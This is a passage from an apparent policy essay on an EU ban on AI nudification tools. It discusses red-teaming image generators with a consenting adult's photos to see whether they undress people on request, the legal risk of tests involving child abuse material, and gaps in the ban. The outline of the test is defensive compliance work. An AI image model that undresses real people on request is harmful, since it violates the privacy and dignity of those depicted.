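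Red-teaming is useful in that second case. A tester could use photographs of a consenting adult to check whether an image generator undresses people on request, how often the same request works, and whether the developer's fix lasts. A regulator could use the tester's records to argue that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. Tests involving child abuse material are legally much riskier. The preamble to the regulation mentions red-teaming for compliance as a legitimate activity, but only where national law provides a defence, so the same test could be lawful in one EU country and a crime in another.

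Bans have gaps too. This one doesn't cover cartoons or pictures of people who can't be identified. It is also hard to enforce against an anonymous developer who has released a model that people can run on their own computers. The ban won agreement partly because few people will publicly defend nudification apps. A chatbot that lets a bookshop manage with two assistants instead of four is much harder to prohibit, because the owner will like it and the customers may too.
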